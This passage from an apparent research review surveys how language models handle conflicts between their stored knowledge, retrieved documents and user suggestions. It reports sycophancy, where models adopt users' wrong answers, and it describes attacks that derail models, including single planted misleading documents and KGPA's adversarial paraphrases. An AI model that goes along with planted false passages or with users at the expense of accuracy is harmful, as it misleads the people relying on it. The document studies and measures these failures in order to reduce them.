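When a model did keep its remembered answer, that answer often appeared in the document. One question was who the main performer was at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show. In the document, Coldplay headlined with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, but the model's remembered answer was Beyoncé. With Llama 2 7B, the remembered answer appeared in the document in 32% to 88% of the cases where the model kept it, compared with 5% to 28% of all cases. Kortukov and colleagues call this *parametric bias*.

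They tested the idea by editing the prompts. Blanking out part of the remembered answer in the document reduced how often models repeated that answer by at most 1.8 points, and many of the affected replies changed to other wrong answers. Adding the remembered answer had a larger effect. When they appended it after the words "Unrelated text", the rate at which Llama 2 7B repeated it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, rose from 0.4% to 12.0%, and the model's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 77.3%. Some of that change may come from having any extra name in the prompt, so isolating the role of memory would require also testing a wrong name that the model hadn't remembered.

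Tests with artificial conflicts seem to have overstated how often models ignore good documents. Kortukov and colleagues report that models in the earlier substitution tests kept their original answers in up to 20% of cases on Natural Questions and up to 75% on NewsQA. But the tests differed in more than realism. The substituted passages contradicted answers that were mostly right, while the real documents contradicted wrong answers, which the models may have been less confident in.

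Another data set supports this explanation. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same six question sets but asked each question several times without context, and kept only wrong answers that came up at least half the time. With the real document in the prompt, Llama 3 8B still gave these more stable wrong answers in 6.8% to 14.4% of cases. Kortukov and colleagues used a different model and different scoring, so this comparison is only suggestive.

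Every document in the real-document study was true, so these results don't show that artificial tests overstate how often *false* documents mislead a model. ClashEval may even understate it, since someone trying to deceive a model would choose something more believable than "Blob Lawnface". Such tests do exaggerate how often models are given false documents, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. If one retrieved passage in 50 were false and the model repeated 60% of the false ones, about 1.2% of its answers would be wrong for this reason.

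### Recall and copying inside the model

Most language models are *transformers*, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a *feed-forward network*, which processes each token separately. Earlier research indicates that the feed-forward networks store much of a model's factual knowledge. Each head and network adds its output to a running total, and the model converts the final total into probabilities for the next token.

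Given the prompt "The currency of France is the French franc. The currency of France is the", some attention heads find what followed the same words earlier in the prompt and make "French franc" more probable. Other parts of the network respond to "France" and make "euro" more probable. The network adds these contributions together, so the larger one determines the answer. *Memory vs. Context?* estimated the probabilities of the true and false capitals after each layer and found that they separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This shows roughly where the outcome becomes visible, but not which components produce it.

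Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, worked out the competition mathematically for a transformer with two layers and one head in each. This small model can learn both to recall the answer that belongs to a subject and to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. If a prompt calls for both, the model gives the remembered answer when

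exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

and copies otherwise. C₁ and C₂ set how much attention the second head pays to the word it could copy and to the subject, and C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the remembered answer. Li and colleagues note that the size of these numbers depends partly on how many training examples the model has seen, which would help explain why popular facts resist better. They also showed that ordinary training can produce a single head that does both jobs, though only under simplifying assumptions.

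Earlier researchers had sorted attention heads into "memory heads" and "context heads", and tried to settle conflicts between the two by switching off one kind. Li and colleagues found that in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, some heads change roles depending on the context. Switching off one head raised the probability of the false answer by 13 percentage points when the context was a single false sentence, but lowered it by 17 points when the context was a coherent false passage. The effects of switching off several heads also interfered with each other. Under coherent false passages, the remembered answer had a probability of 3%. Switching off the most helpful head raised this to 12%, and switching off the best three raised it to 24%, but switching off the best ten raised it to only 14%.

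### Changing the balance from inside

To get around this, Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE ("Just Run Twice"). It uses four example questions to find heads that push the answer in the same direction in every type of conflict. The model then processes each prompt twice. The first run records the outputs of the chosen heads, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs back in, so a change to one head can't distort the outputs recorded from the next. Li and colleagues tested six models with at most 8 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy for two of them, averaged over six kinds of fact.

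| Model | No context | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, unmodified | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2B with JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, unmodified | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2 7B with JuICE | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

Coherent false passages removed nearly every correct answer, and JuICE restored nearly all of them. The passages must therefore have kept the stored facts out of the answers without erasing them. Instructing Gemma to answer from memory helped much less, bringing its accuracy on coherent passages to 10.5%. An older method that removes attention heads brought it to 42.4%, but cut Gemma's accuracy without any context from 78.1% to 61.2%.

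The experiment shows that changing these heads changes the model's answer, but not that the same heads normally determine it, because a strong enough push at many points in a network could change its output. Changing the heads also doesn't give the model a way to tell a true passage from a false one. JuICE can also push the model towards the context, and on five tests that reward following the prompt it raised Gemma's average from 45.0% to 66.2%. But someone has to choose the direction in advance, and pushing towards memory would bring back an outdated answer as readily as a correct one.

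ParamMute instead modifies the feed-forward networks, and it steers the model only toward the context. Huang and colleagues measured the share of active units in each feed-forward network of Llama 3 8B during a reply. In the middle and later layers, this share was higher for wrong closed-book answers that contradicted the document than for answers that agreed with it. They then set the activations in eight of these networks to zero and trained the model further to use the supplied documents.

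In the test on real documents, the unmodified model's responses matched the document's answer 63.4% of the time and the model's old wrong answer 10.9% of the time, averaged over the six question sets.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Gave the document's answer | Gave the old wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Training only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Silenced networks only | 68.6% | 6.3% |
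| Both (ParamMute) | 69.5% | 6.2% |

Silencing the networks and training the model each achieve most of the improvement on their own. Doing both lowers the rate of old wrong answers by less than one percentage point compared with training only. The choice of networks matters somewhat. When Huang and colleagues silenced randomly chosen ones instead, the model gave the old answer 7.2% of the time, slightly more than with training only.

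The results of their causal test also have other possible explanations. Silencing the eight networks made the model less likely to produce the old wrong answers, as expected if these networks supply them. But damaging a network can make many kinds of text less likely, so the result would be stronger evidence alongside the same measurement for answers that agreed with the document. Silencing ten or more networks made the model much worse at using the documents, which suggests that these layers do more than store facts.

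ParamMute has a much larger effect when the passage is false. On the question-answering part of ConFiQA, a test whose passages contradict real facts, the share of replies that followed the passage rose from 26.2% to 81.2%. Ordinary training on question answering had already raised it to 78.0%. Huang and colleagues count this as an improvement in faithfulness, but a system that searches the open web would then repeat about three times as many false claims.

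## When the supplied sources contradict each other

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* that the right response to conflicting sources depends on why they differ. For example, web pages may give 35, 37 or 38 as the number of countries that have recognized same-sex marriage because they date from different times, so a model should give the latest count. Sources also disagree about whether fasting is good for people with diabetes, but the newest page doesn't settle that question, so the model should describe the disagreement.

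### Why documents disagree

Besides a label for "no conflict", their scheme has four categories.

| Why the answers differ | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| A source is wrong | Two dates for the start of season 5 of *Prison Break* | Give the right answer and leave out the wrong one |
| A source is out of date | The number of countries with same-sex marriage | Give the latest answer, perhaps mentioning older figures as older |
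| The question has several good answers | "CI" in the police can mean confidential informant or circle inspector | Give all of them, without presenting them as a debate |
| People or studies really disagree | Fasting with diabetes | Describe each side neutrally |

Cattan and colleagues distinguish ambiguous questions from real controversies by asking whether one person could accept all the answers at once. Anybody can accept that "CI" has two meanings, so a question about what it means is ambiguous. A fact from a knowledge graph can disagree with a passage for the same reasons.

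Some conflicts disappear when the model gets more text. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets on Google's results page gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles showed that the years belonged to different events, such as the founding of a company division or the release of a first car. A system that cuts documents into short passages can therefore create a conflict that the documents don't contain.

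### How often search results conflict

In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) measured how often search results conflict when a question has a single right answer. They took the questions labeled unambiguous in the AmbigQA dataset and retrieved up to ten Google results for each. Crowd workers who had passed an exam then read each result separately and noted every different answer. About 25% of the 1,510 questions had at least two different answers in the results, and 10% had at least three. Results conflicted for almost 40% of questions beginning with "how" and about 20% of those beginning with "who".

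The 25% is a rough figure. Only one worker labeled each question, though one of the researchers checked 50 of them and agreed reasonably well with the workers on which had conflicts (a kappa of 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The workers counted any two different answers as a conflict, even if the sources didn't strictly contradict each other. The researchers also used Google's snippets, which can disagree when the full pages don't. But the sample leaves out ambiguous and controversial questions, which would presumably produce more conflicts.

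In CONFLICTS, a test set built by Cattan and colleagues, annotators found disagreement between sources for 297 of 458 queries, or 65%. The researchers picked queries that seemed likely to produce conflicts, so this isn't a natural rate. Annotators attributed 62 cases to outdated information and only 5 to misinformation, probably because search engines keep most misinformation out of their top ten results. WikiContradict, another test set, also uses naturally occurring conflicts. According to Cattan and colleagues, its creators used Wikipedia's own tags to find contradictions and had annotators write questions about pairs of conflicting paragraphs.

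Models do worse on questions with conflicting results. GPT-4o-mini's exact-match score was 42.5% on those questions and 54.1% on the others, while Claude 3 Sonnet scored 35.8% and 53.1%. Conflict may explain only part of the gap, because questions on which web pages disagree may also be harder for other reasons.

Liu and colleagues also asked the workers to explain their choices in a sentence, and trained Phi-3-medium to write such explanations before answering. The model scored 47.3% on questions with conflicts, up from 44.4% when trained on the answers alone, and 57.3% on questions without conflicts, up from 51.3%. The gain was about twice as large on questions without conflicts, so the explanations probably made the model better at answering questions in general rather than at resolving conflicts.

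When the workers chose between conflicting answers, their most common reason was that most of the results agreed. They also relied on trustworthy sources and their own common sense, and less often on dates. However, at least half of the results supported one answer in only 29% of the conflicts. Telling the models to use a majority vote changed their scores on questions with conflicts by only about two points, up for Claude and Phi-3 and down for GPT-4o-mini. Giving GPT-4o-mini only the results from trusted sites lowered its F1 score from 59.3 to 57.5 on questions with conflicts and from 70.1 to 63.6 on the rest, perhaps because the filter also removed useful pages.

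### Named sources and repeated text

In search results, a reliable source may also be better written, or agree with what the model already knows. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated these factors by inventing both the facts and the sources. They gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two small tables about a fictional person, building or organization. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. No model could have learned the answer in training, and the table format removed differences in style. The measure is the change in an answer's probability when the tables are given named sources:

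source preference = P(answer A | tables with sources) − P(answer A | tables without sources)

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title mattered little.

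Schuster and colleagues then paired a government agency's table with conflicting claims from social media users who agreed with each other, and measured how much the preference shifted.

| Shown against one government table | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table that names both users as its source | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

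When the social media table appeared twice, all the models switched to its version, even if both copies came from one user. They kept the government's version when the social media table appeared only once, with two users named as its source. So the models responded mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of users it came from.

That is a serious weakness when several pages copy the same mistake. Suppose a blog says that a bridge opened in 1972, two other sites copy the post, and the city's own record correctly says 1962. If each source is right 80% of the time and only these two dates are possible, three independent reports against one would give odds of 16 to 1 for 1972:

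(0.8 / 0.2)³ × (0.2 / 0.8) = 16

But the copies add no evidence, so the blog counts once and the odds are even. If the city's record is right 90% of the time, the odds become 9 to 4 in favor of 1962. A model that counts passages would still pick 1972.

Schuster and colleagues tested at most two copies. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested up to three false documents in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, using 200 ambiguous questions that each had two correct answers. One document supported each correct answer, and the false documents all supported the same wrong one. The test was strict, because a reply had to include both correct answers and leave out the wrong one. Still, the model clearly became less reliable as more documents repeated the wrong answer. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell by 46% as the number of false documents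 increased.

In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to assess the sources and ignore "simple repetition" weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Training worked better. When they trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice, and also instructed it to consider credibility, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2 when a government agency contradicted a social media user. Deleting the duplicate would also have worked in this experiment, but on the web people reword what they copy, which makes duplicates harder to detect.

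### One false document can be enough

Tests of 2026 models show that a false claim can mislead a model without being repeated. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents, which are models that run their own searches before answering, by adding a single misleading document to the material they could find. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%. With the document added, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 26.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5 scored only 1.0% each.

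In most of the new errors, the model gave the false value from the added document. GPT-5.4 switched to that value on 80.4% of the tasks it had previously solved, and MiMo v2.5 on 96.3%, although their accuracy without the document was almost identical (81.7% and 82.0%). A test that uses only reliable documents would not have shown this difference. The software around the model matters too. With an agent program called MiroFlow, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 22.0%, still a large drop but a smaller one. These documents were made to mislead, so an ordinary mistake on a web page might cause fewer errors.

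### Order, relevance and memory

The order of the documents can also affect which answer a model chooses. Schuster and colleagues showed each pair of tables in both orders to keep position from distorting their results. Models that were more affected by position had weaker source preferences (a correlation of −0.4), so the effect of a named source may be larger than measured.

Earlier research found that models preferred passages that were more relevant to the question, that another language model had written, or that agreed with their parametric knowledge. Xie and colleagues, for example, found that when one passage supported the answer a model had given without sources and another contradicted it, the model tended to keep its answer. Models rarely did so when every passage contradicted them, so even one supporting passage seems to make a model much less likely to abandon its original answer.

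Relying on the model's memory helps when a question has one right answer, but it can hide other right answers when there are several. Wang and colleagues tested this with Astute RAG, which compares the documents with the model's own knowledge, groups those that agree and answers from the most reliable group. The table compares Astute RAG with putting all the documents into one prompt and with MADAM-RAG, the researchers' own method.

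| Model and method | FaithEval: one right answer | AmbigDocs: several right answers | RAMDocs: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, one prompt | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Astute RAG | 37.1% | 46.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one prompt | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Astute RAG | 34.0% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

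The FaithEval column uses that test's inconsistent task, but here the correct reply is the true answer rather than "conflict". Astute RAG raised both models' scores on FaithEval and lowered them on AmbigDocs, where GPT-4o-mini lost more than 36 points. GPT-4o-mini scored 31.0% on FaithEval when it answered from memory without any documents, and it scored lower when the conflicting passages were put in one prompt.

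### Ambiguity, falsehood and noise together

Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a dataset that mixes several problems in one set of documents. For the question of when Michael Jordan was born, one document may give 1963 for the basketball player, another 1956 for the professor of the same name, and a third may falsely give 1998. A good reply gives the first two dates, says whom they belong to, and omits the third. Each of the 500 questions has an average of 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents. One to three documents support each valid answer, and each question also has zero to two false documents and zero to two irrelevant or low-quality ones. A reply counts as correct only if it contains every valid answer and no false ones.

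MADAM-RAG has a separate copy of the model answer from each document, so that a professor who appears in one document isn't overlooked when several others are about a basketball player with the same name. Another call to the model, the aggregator, compares the answers, decides which of them can be correct at the same time, and writes a summary with its reasons. The copies read the summary and can revise their answers. This repeats until no copy changes its answer, for at most three rounds.

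MADAM-RAG had the highest score in every comparison, but its advantage on RAMDocs was small. Llama 3.3 70B gained 1.8 points over the single prompt, or nine questions out of 500. Qwen 2.5 72B gained 5.8 points but still reached only 26.4%. With five or six documents, three rounds take about 20 model calls instead of one. On FaithEval, the aggregator raised Llama's score by 19 points and the extra rounds added 5.3, so a single round might keep much of the benefit with fewer calls. MADAM-RAG's score fell as the number of false documents rose, though it stayed above the other methods.

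### Noticing a conflict, locating it and answering well

A model can notice an error in a passage without knowing whether it affects the question. In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested these steps separately with GPT-3.5. Their conflicts were between a passage and the model's own knowledge, but the same steps apply when two documents disagree. They had the model write short texts about some 9,000 subjects, then swapped names, dates or other entities in the texts.

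In the first task, the model had to say whether a text conflicted with what it knew. In the second, it also got a question and had to say whether the conflict affected the answer. In the third, it had to give both its own answer and the text's. The F1 scores for the first two tasks are calculated from reported conflicts rather than shared words.

| Prompt | Noticing (F1) | Locating (F1) | Giving both answers |
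|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.25 | 0.24 | 3.1% |
| Reason step by step | 0.78 | 0.52 | 47.3% |
| Ask and answer sub-questions first | 0.65 | 0.62 | 46.4% |
| The researchers' own instructions | 0.80 | 0.54 | 56.9% |

With the plain instruction, GPT-3.5 reported only 14% of the altered texts, but its reports were almost always correct. Step-by-step reasoning was better for noticing conflicts than the prompt that was best for locating them. The researchers' own instructions improved noticing and answering more than locating. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the scores matter less than the finding that a prompt can improve one ability without improving the others.

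Newer models have also failed to act on conflicts. In one version of the *Whose Facts Win?* experiment, the models could choose "Can't be answered", the sensible choice when two unsourced tables about a fictional person disagreed. Eight of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 10%. Only Qwen 2.5 32B gave it more than 50%, and naming the sources lowered that probability from 59.4% to 45.8%.

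On CONFLICTS, five models identified the type of conflict correctly in 53% to 65% of cases, compared with 35% for always choosing "no conflict". When there was a right answer, their replies to an ordinary prompt contained it 87% to 92% of the time, but only 59% to 68% of replies took the form that the type of conflict called for. For example, one reply about *Prison Break* correctly stated that season 5 premiered on April 4, 2017, but also repeated an incorrect release date of May 30.

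When Cattan and colleagues told the models the correct type of conflict, the share of replies in the right form rose by 24 points on average, to between 88% and 91%, while the share containing the right answer barely changed. The models could write the appropriate kind of reply, but often didn't work out which kind was needed. When they had to identify the type themselves before replying, the gain was 9 points. Better identification didn't always lead to better replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the type correctly more often than GPT-4o (65.3% against 59.2%), but after this step their replies were about equally good (75.1% and 74.9%).

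*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) splits the task into more steps. Its prompt has the model judge whether each document supports an answer, name the type of conflict and plan a reply before writing it. The prompt lets the model refuse only when all the documents are irrelevant or still can't answer the question, so disagreement alone isn't a reason to refuse.

In the CONFLICTS test, identifying the type of conflict before answering helped most with real controversies. With reasoning turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash described the dispute properly in 36.2% of those cases with the ordinary prompt and 73.3% with the extra step. On questions without a conflict, its score fell from 78.4% to 74.7%. This 3.7-point drop is uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the replies, including its own, and its judgments matched human ones in only 89 of 100 sampled cases. But hedging was already a common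 error on questions without a conflict, and asking a model to look for disagreement may encourage it to express doubt where the sources agree.

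## Misleading questions and instructions about which source to trust

A question can mislead a model by containing a false premise ("Why did France go back to the franc?") or suggesting a wrong answer ("What is France's currency? I think it's the franc"). Either one puts a false claim in the prompt, much as a bad passage does. Other changes can also mislead the model, but only by making the question harder to read correctly. The user can add an irrelevant sentence ("My grandmother collected old coins"), reword or negate the question ("Which of France's neighbors doesn't use the euro?"), or misspell a name ("Frnace").

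### False premises

A good reply to a question with a false premise points out the error or declines to answer. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) put 110 such questions to a small model that runs on the user's device. The model invented answers to 69.1% of them and abstained on the rest. It refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. A comparable Gemma model invented answers 42.7 percentage points less often. *MultiHoax* (2025) reports that recent models easily handle the false-premise questions that earlier models failed, and argues for testing them on subtler false premises.

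False premises may be harder to detect in questions people really ask. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 500 sound questions and 500 with a false premise from a Reddit forum. When asked directly whether each question was sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound ones an average score of 0.93 and the flawed ones 0.84. On a measure of how well such scores separate the two groups, where 0.5 is chance, four models reached 0.64 to 0.67 and a fifth got 0.43.

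One remedy is to have the model list the assumptions behind a question and check each one. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tests how well models check such assumptions. One of its data sets pairs true assumptions built from Wikidata triples with false versions made by swapping an entity.

| Model and evidence | False assumptions rejected | True assumptions accepted |
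|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no passages | 96.0% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 95.0% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no passages | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, four passages | 95.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 93.7% | 76.3% |

The models caught nearly all the false assumptions but also rejected many true ones. This matters because most questions don't contain a false assumption. Wang and colleagues labeled 100 real user questions and found that about 13% did. Suppose 1,000 questions each rest on one assumption, and 130 of those assumptions are false. Gemini with web search would catch about 122 of the false assumptions but wrongly reject about 206 of the 870 true ones. It did worse on questions about cancer, accepting only 31% of the true assumptions.

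When 13% of the questions had false premises, simply answering got the best overall score in their tests. The scoring favors that method somewhat, because a reply to a sound question gets full marks if it doesn't try to correct the user, even if the answer is wrong. Still, the false rejections are a real drawback. The two studies also found opposite errors, with models in one calling flawed questions sound and models in the other calling true assumptions false. The studies used different models and questions, but they also used different checks. Judging a whole question seems to push models toward accepting it, while verifying a single statement seems to push them toward rejecting it. Neither check separates true from false very well.

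### When the user suggests an answer

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Check My Work?* (2025), a simulated student mentioned an answer along with the question. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 15%, and a right one raised it by up to 14.7%. Both extremes came from GPT-4.1-nano, and the effects were generally much smaller for the full-sized GPT models.

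Accuracy alone can hide some of the harm a wrong suggestion does. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search queries, each once on its own and once with a sentence such as "I think the answer is No. What do you think?" The models could reply yes, no or uncertain. The table shows the percentage of each kind of reply before and after a wrong suggestion.

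| Model | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 53.3 → 51.7 | 20.6 → 26.8 | 26.2 → 21.5 |
| Qwen-Plus, reasoning on | 61.3 → 56.1 | 29.3 → 41.4 | 9.5 → 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.5 → 47.4 | 21.0 → 22.1 | 27.5 → 30.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 56.7 → 54.8 | 19.9 → 26.9 | 23.3 → 18.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 44.3 → 42.1 | 12.5 → 21.6 | 43.2 → 36.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, reasoning on | 62.8 → 63.0 | 21.1 → 31.1 | 16.1 → 5.9 |

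When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy changed by between −5.2 and +0.2 points, and wrong answers rose by up to 12.1 points. Doubao with reasoning kept its accuracy but gave 10 points more wrong answers, because it said it was uncertain much less often. Qwen with reasoning gave the user's wrong answer to 56.1% of the questions on which it had first been uncertain. The accuracy of DeepSeek without reasoning also fell when the suggestion was right, from 51.5% to 48.1%, so most of its loss doesn't seem to come from agreeing with the user.

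Liu and colleagues then told the models not to go along with the user's view unless it was factually true. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 63.3% for Qwen with reasoning. Doubao without reasoning gave fewer wrong answers (12.3%, down from 21.6%) but also fewer correct ones (37.8%, down from 42.1%), and replied "uncertain" half the time. The prompt also explained when to reply "uncertain", which may have encouraged that answer.

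Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models treat a user's claim much as they treat any other claim in the prompt. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. The models followed the sentence more often when it cited an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool than when the user offered it as a personal belief, and least often when it cited an unnamed friend. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's option. Telling a model that the user would never see its reply made little difference, so pleasing the user probably isn't the main reason models change their answers.

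A model can reasonably follow a source that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions, and a source is right on 90%, independently of the model. The source is right and the model wrong in 18% of cases, while the reverse happens in 8%. When exactly one of them is right, the model should follow the source, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

A model that resists users may also resist good corrections. Shapira and colleagues ran a second comparison in which half the suggestions corrected a mistake the model had made. Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% from a credible source, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. These rates include both good and bad suggestions, so they don't measure errors. Even if every suggestion Opus accepted from the credible source was a correction, it rejected nearly half of that source's corrections.

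To look for a shared cause of giving in to users and accepting corrections from reliable sources, the researchers tested two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used examples of each model giving in to a user to pick 1,000 weights that supported this behavior, then set those weights to zero. The models gave in to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts and reference works. Their scores on general tests barely changed. When the researchers picked the weights from examples with reliable sources instead, about a third were the same as before, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with new samples. The two behaviors therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights.

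### Rewording, and tests made from a knowledge graph

Irrelevant sentences, paraphrases and misspellings don't assert a wrong answer, so their effects are harder to predict. *PromptRobust* (2023), an early test suite, altered prompts for tasks such as translation, mathematics and reading comprehension to imitate plausible user errors. At least 85% of the people in its human study found the altered prompts acceptable. Developers have long since replaced the models it tested. The later *Memory vs. Context?* experiments, described above, showed that irrelevant text and rewording can change a model's answers considerably.

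Pei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *KGPA*, used knowledge graphs to produce misleading paraphrases automatically. Their method starts from a triple such as (Isaac Newton, place of birth, England). Software either keeps the triple or swaps one part of it, which gives a statement with a known label: true, wrong entity or wrong relation. A template or a language model turns the triple into a sentence. The model under test then rewrites the sentence, with instructions to keep its meaning but make it look as if it belonged under another label. The same model scores how close the rewrite is to the original, and if the score is too low, the original sentence stays in the test. Finally, the model labels both versions. KGPA's attack success rate differs from the one used for poisoning:

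attack success rate = sentences labeled correctly before the rewrite and wrongly after it / sentences labeled correctly before the rewrite

With model-written sentences from T-REx, a general graph based on Wikipedia, the attack success rate was 6.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, 13.3% for GPT-4o and 44.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 60.6% to 56.7%. On UMLS, a medical graph, the rate for GPT-4 Turbo was much higher, at 34.7%.

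These numbers are hard to interpret. The three labels were equally common, so random guessing would get about 33% right, but GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled only 18–28% of the original sentences correctly, depending on the graph. Many of the answers that the attack "overturned" may have been lucky guesses. The model under test also wrote and filtered its own attacks, so a low rate can mean that it resists paraphrases well or that it writes weak ones. The paper also gives both 41.9% and 77.9% for one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's results. *SelfPrompt* (2024) used the same three labels with 1,000 adversarial prompts per model and graph, and added open models such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

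### Where wording can mislead a graph system

KGPA uses the knowledge graph to write and grade the test. The model labels each sentence without access to the triples, so the results don't show whether grounding a model in a graph protects it against misleading wording.

To interpret a question, a system that answers from a knowledge graph first finds the entity the question is about, then selects relevant triples or writes a formal query for them. Wording can cause an error at either step. If the user asks which currency people use in "Pairs", the system may find no entity or pick the wrong one. If it picks Paris, Texas, instead of Paris, France, the answer will be wrong even if every triple it retrieves is true. A negated question needs a query that excludes the right things, and leaving out the "not" reverses the result.

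A knowledge graph can help a model correct a false premise, but not always. If a user asks "Why did France go back to the franc?", a search for facts about France may return (France, currency, euro), which gives the model a reason to correct the user. But a query for the date of France's return to the franc finds nothing, and the model can't tell from an empty result whether the event never happened or the graph is incomplete. If it has been told to use only the supplied facts, it then has nothing to answer from. A user's suggestion can also affect what the search finds. If the software searches for "franc" because the user mentioned it, it may retrieve an old triple about the franc that appears to confirm the mistake.

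Graph facts may still help once the software has found the right ones. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, models were especially likely to adopt an answer from a lookup tool. A triple that the prompt presents as a lookup result would therefore probably outweigh a user's mistaken belief, though a wrong triple would probably also outweigh a user's correct belief. The benefit may be modest, because in the premise checks by Wang and colleagues, adding four relevant passages helped Llama recognize true assumptions but made Gemini worse at it. Neither study put graph triples in the prompt, so this evidence is indirect.

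### Instructions that say which source wins

Developers can also tell the model what to do when its sources disagree. Telling it to check the passage before using it seems sensible, but prompts with this instruction often also state that the passage takes priority. Lai and Huang (2026) tested the effects of such prompts in *FutureBench*.

The study used 3,629 questions about dated news events. Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages for each question: one that supports the right answer, one that supports a specific false answer, and one that doesn't settle the question. The study also includes closed-book answers from six models. 1,827 of the questions concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the training cutoffs of the five models tested on them. The other 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models.

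The "Baseline" prompt tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and, if they conflict, to give the answer it believes. The "Verify" prompt tells it to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, and to abstain if not. This prompt also makes the passage the "primary basis" for the decision, though the model may use its own knowledge to spot obvious contradictions. These are the results for the earlier events.

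| Model | False answers adopted: Baseline | False answers adopted: Verify | Correct with true passage: Baseline | Correct with true passage: Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

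Verify raised false-answer adoption in all five models. Since each model answered the same questions with the same passages under both prompts, the change depends only on the questions where its behavior differed:

change in percentage points = 100 × (b − c) / N

Here b is the number of questions on which the model adopted the false answer only under Verify, c is the number on which it did so only under Baseline, and N is the number of questions. For o4-mini, b was 976, c was 6, and N was 1,825 because two questions lacked a complete pair of labels:

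100 × (976 − 6) / 1,825 ≈ 53

o4-mini adopted the false answer to 612 questions under both the Baseline and Verify prompts, and to 231 under neither. It adopted the false answer to another 976 only under Verify, and had answered 707 of these correctly under Baseline. For example, when a passage named Julian Castro as Joe Biden's December 2020 nominee for health secretary, o4-mini kept the correct answer, Xavier Becerra, under Baseline but answered Castro under Verify.

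Verify also made the models less accurate with true passages, and nearly all of the lost answers became abstentions (536 of 550 for GPT-5.1). The passages may partly explain why a check would lead a model to refuse a true passage and accept a false one. Under Verify, every model gave the false passage's answer more often than the true passage's answer (74.8% against 62.5% for GPT-5.1), which suggests that the false passages stated their answers more clearly. The automatic check on a true passage only confirmed that it contained the right answer somewhere. Gemini also judged the replies. A second model agreed with it on 92% of a sample of 200, but the paper reports no human checks of those labels.

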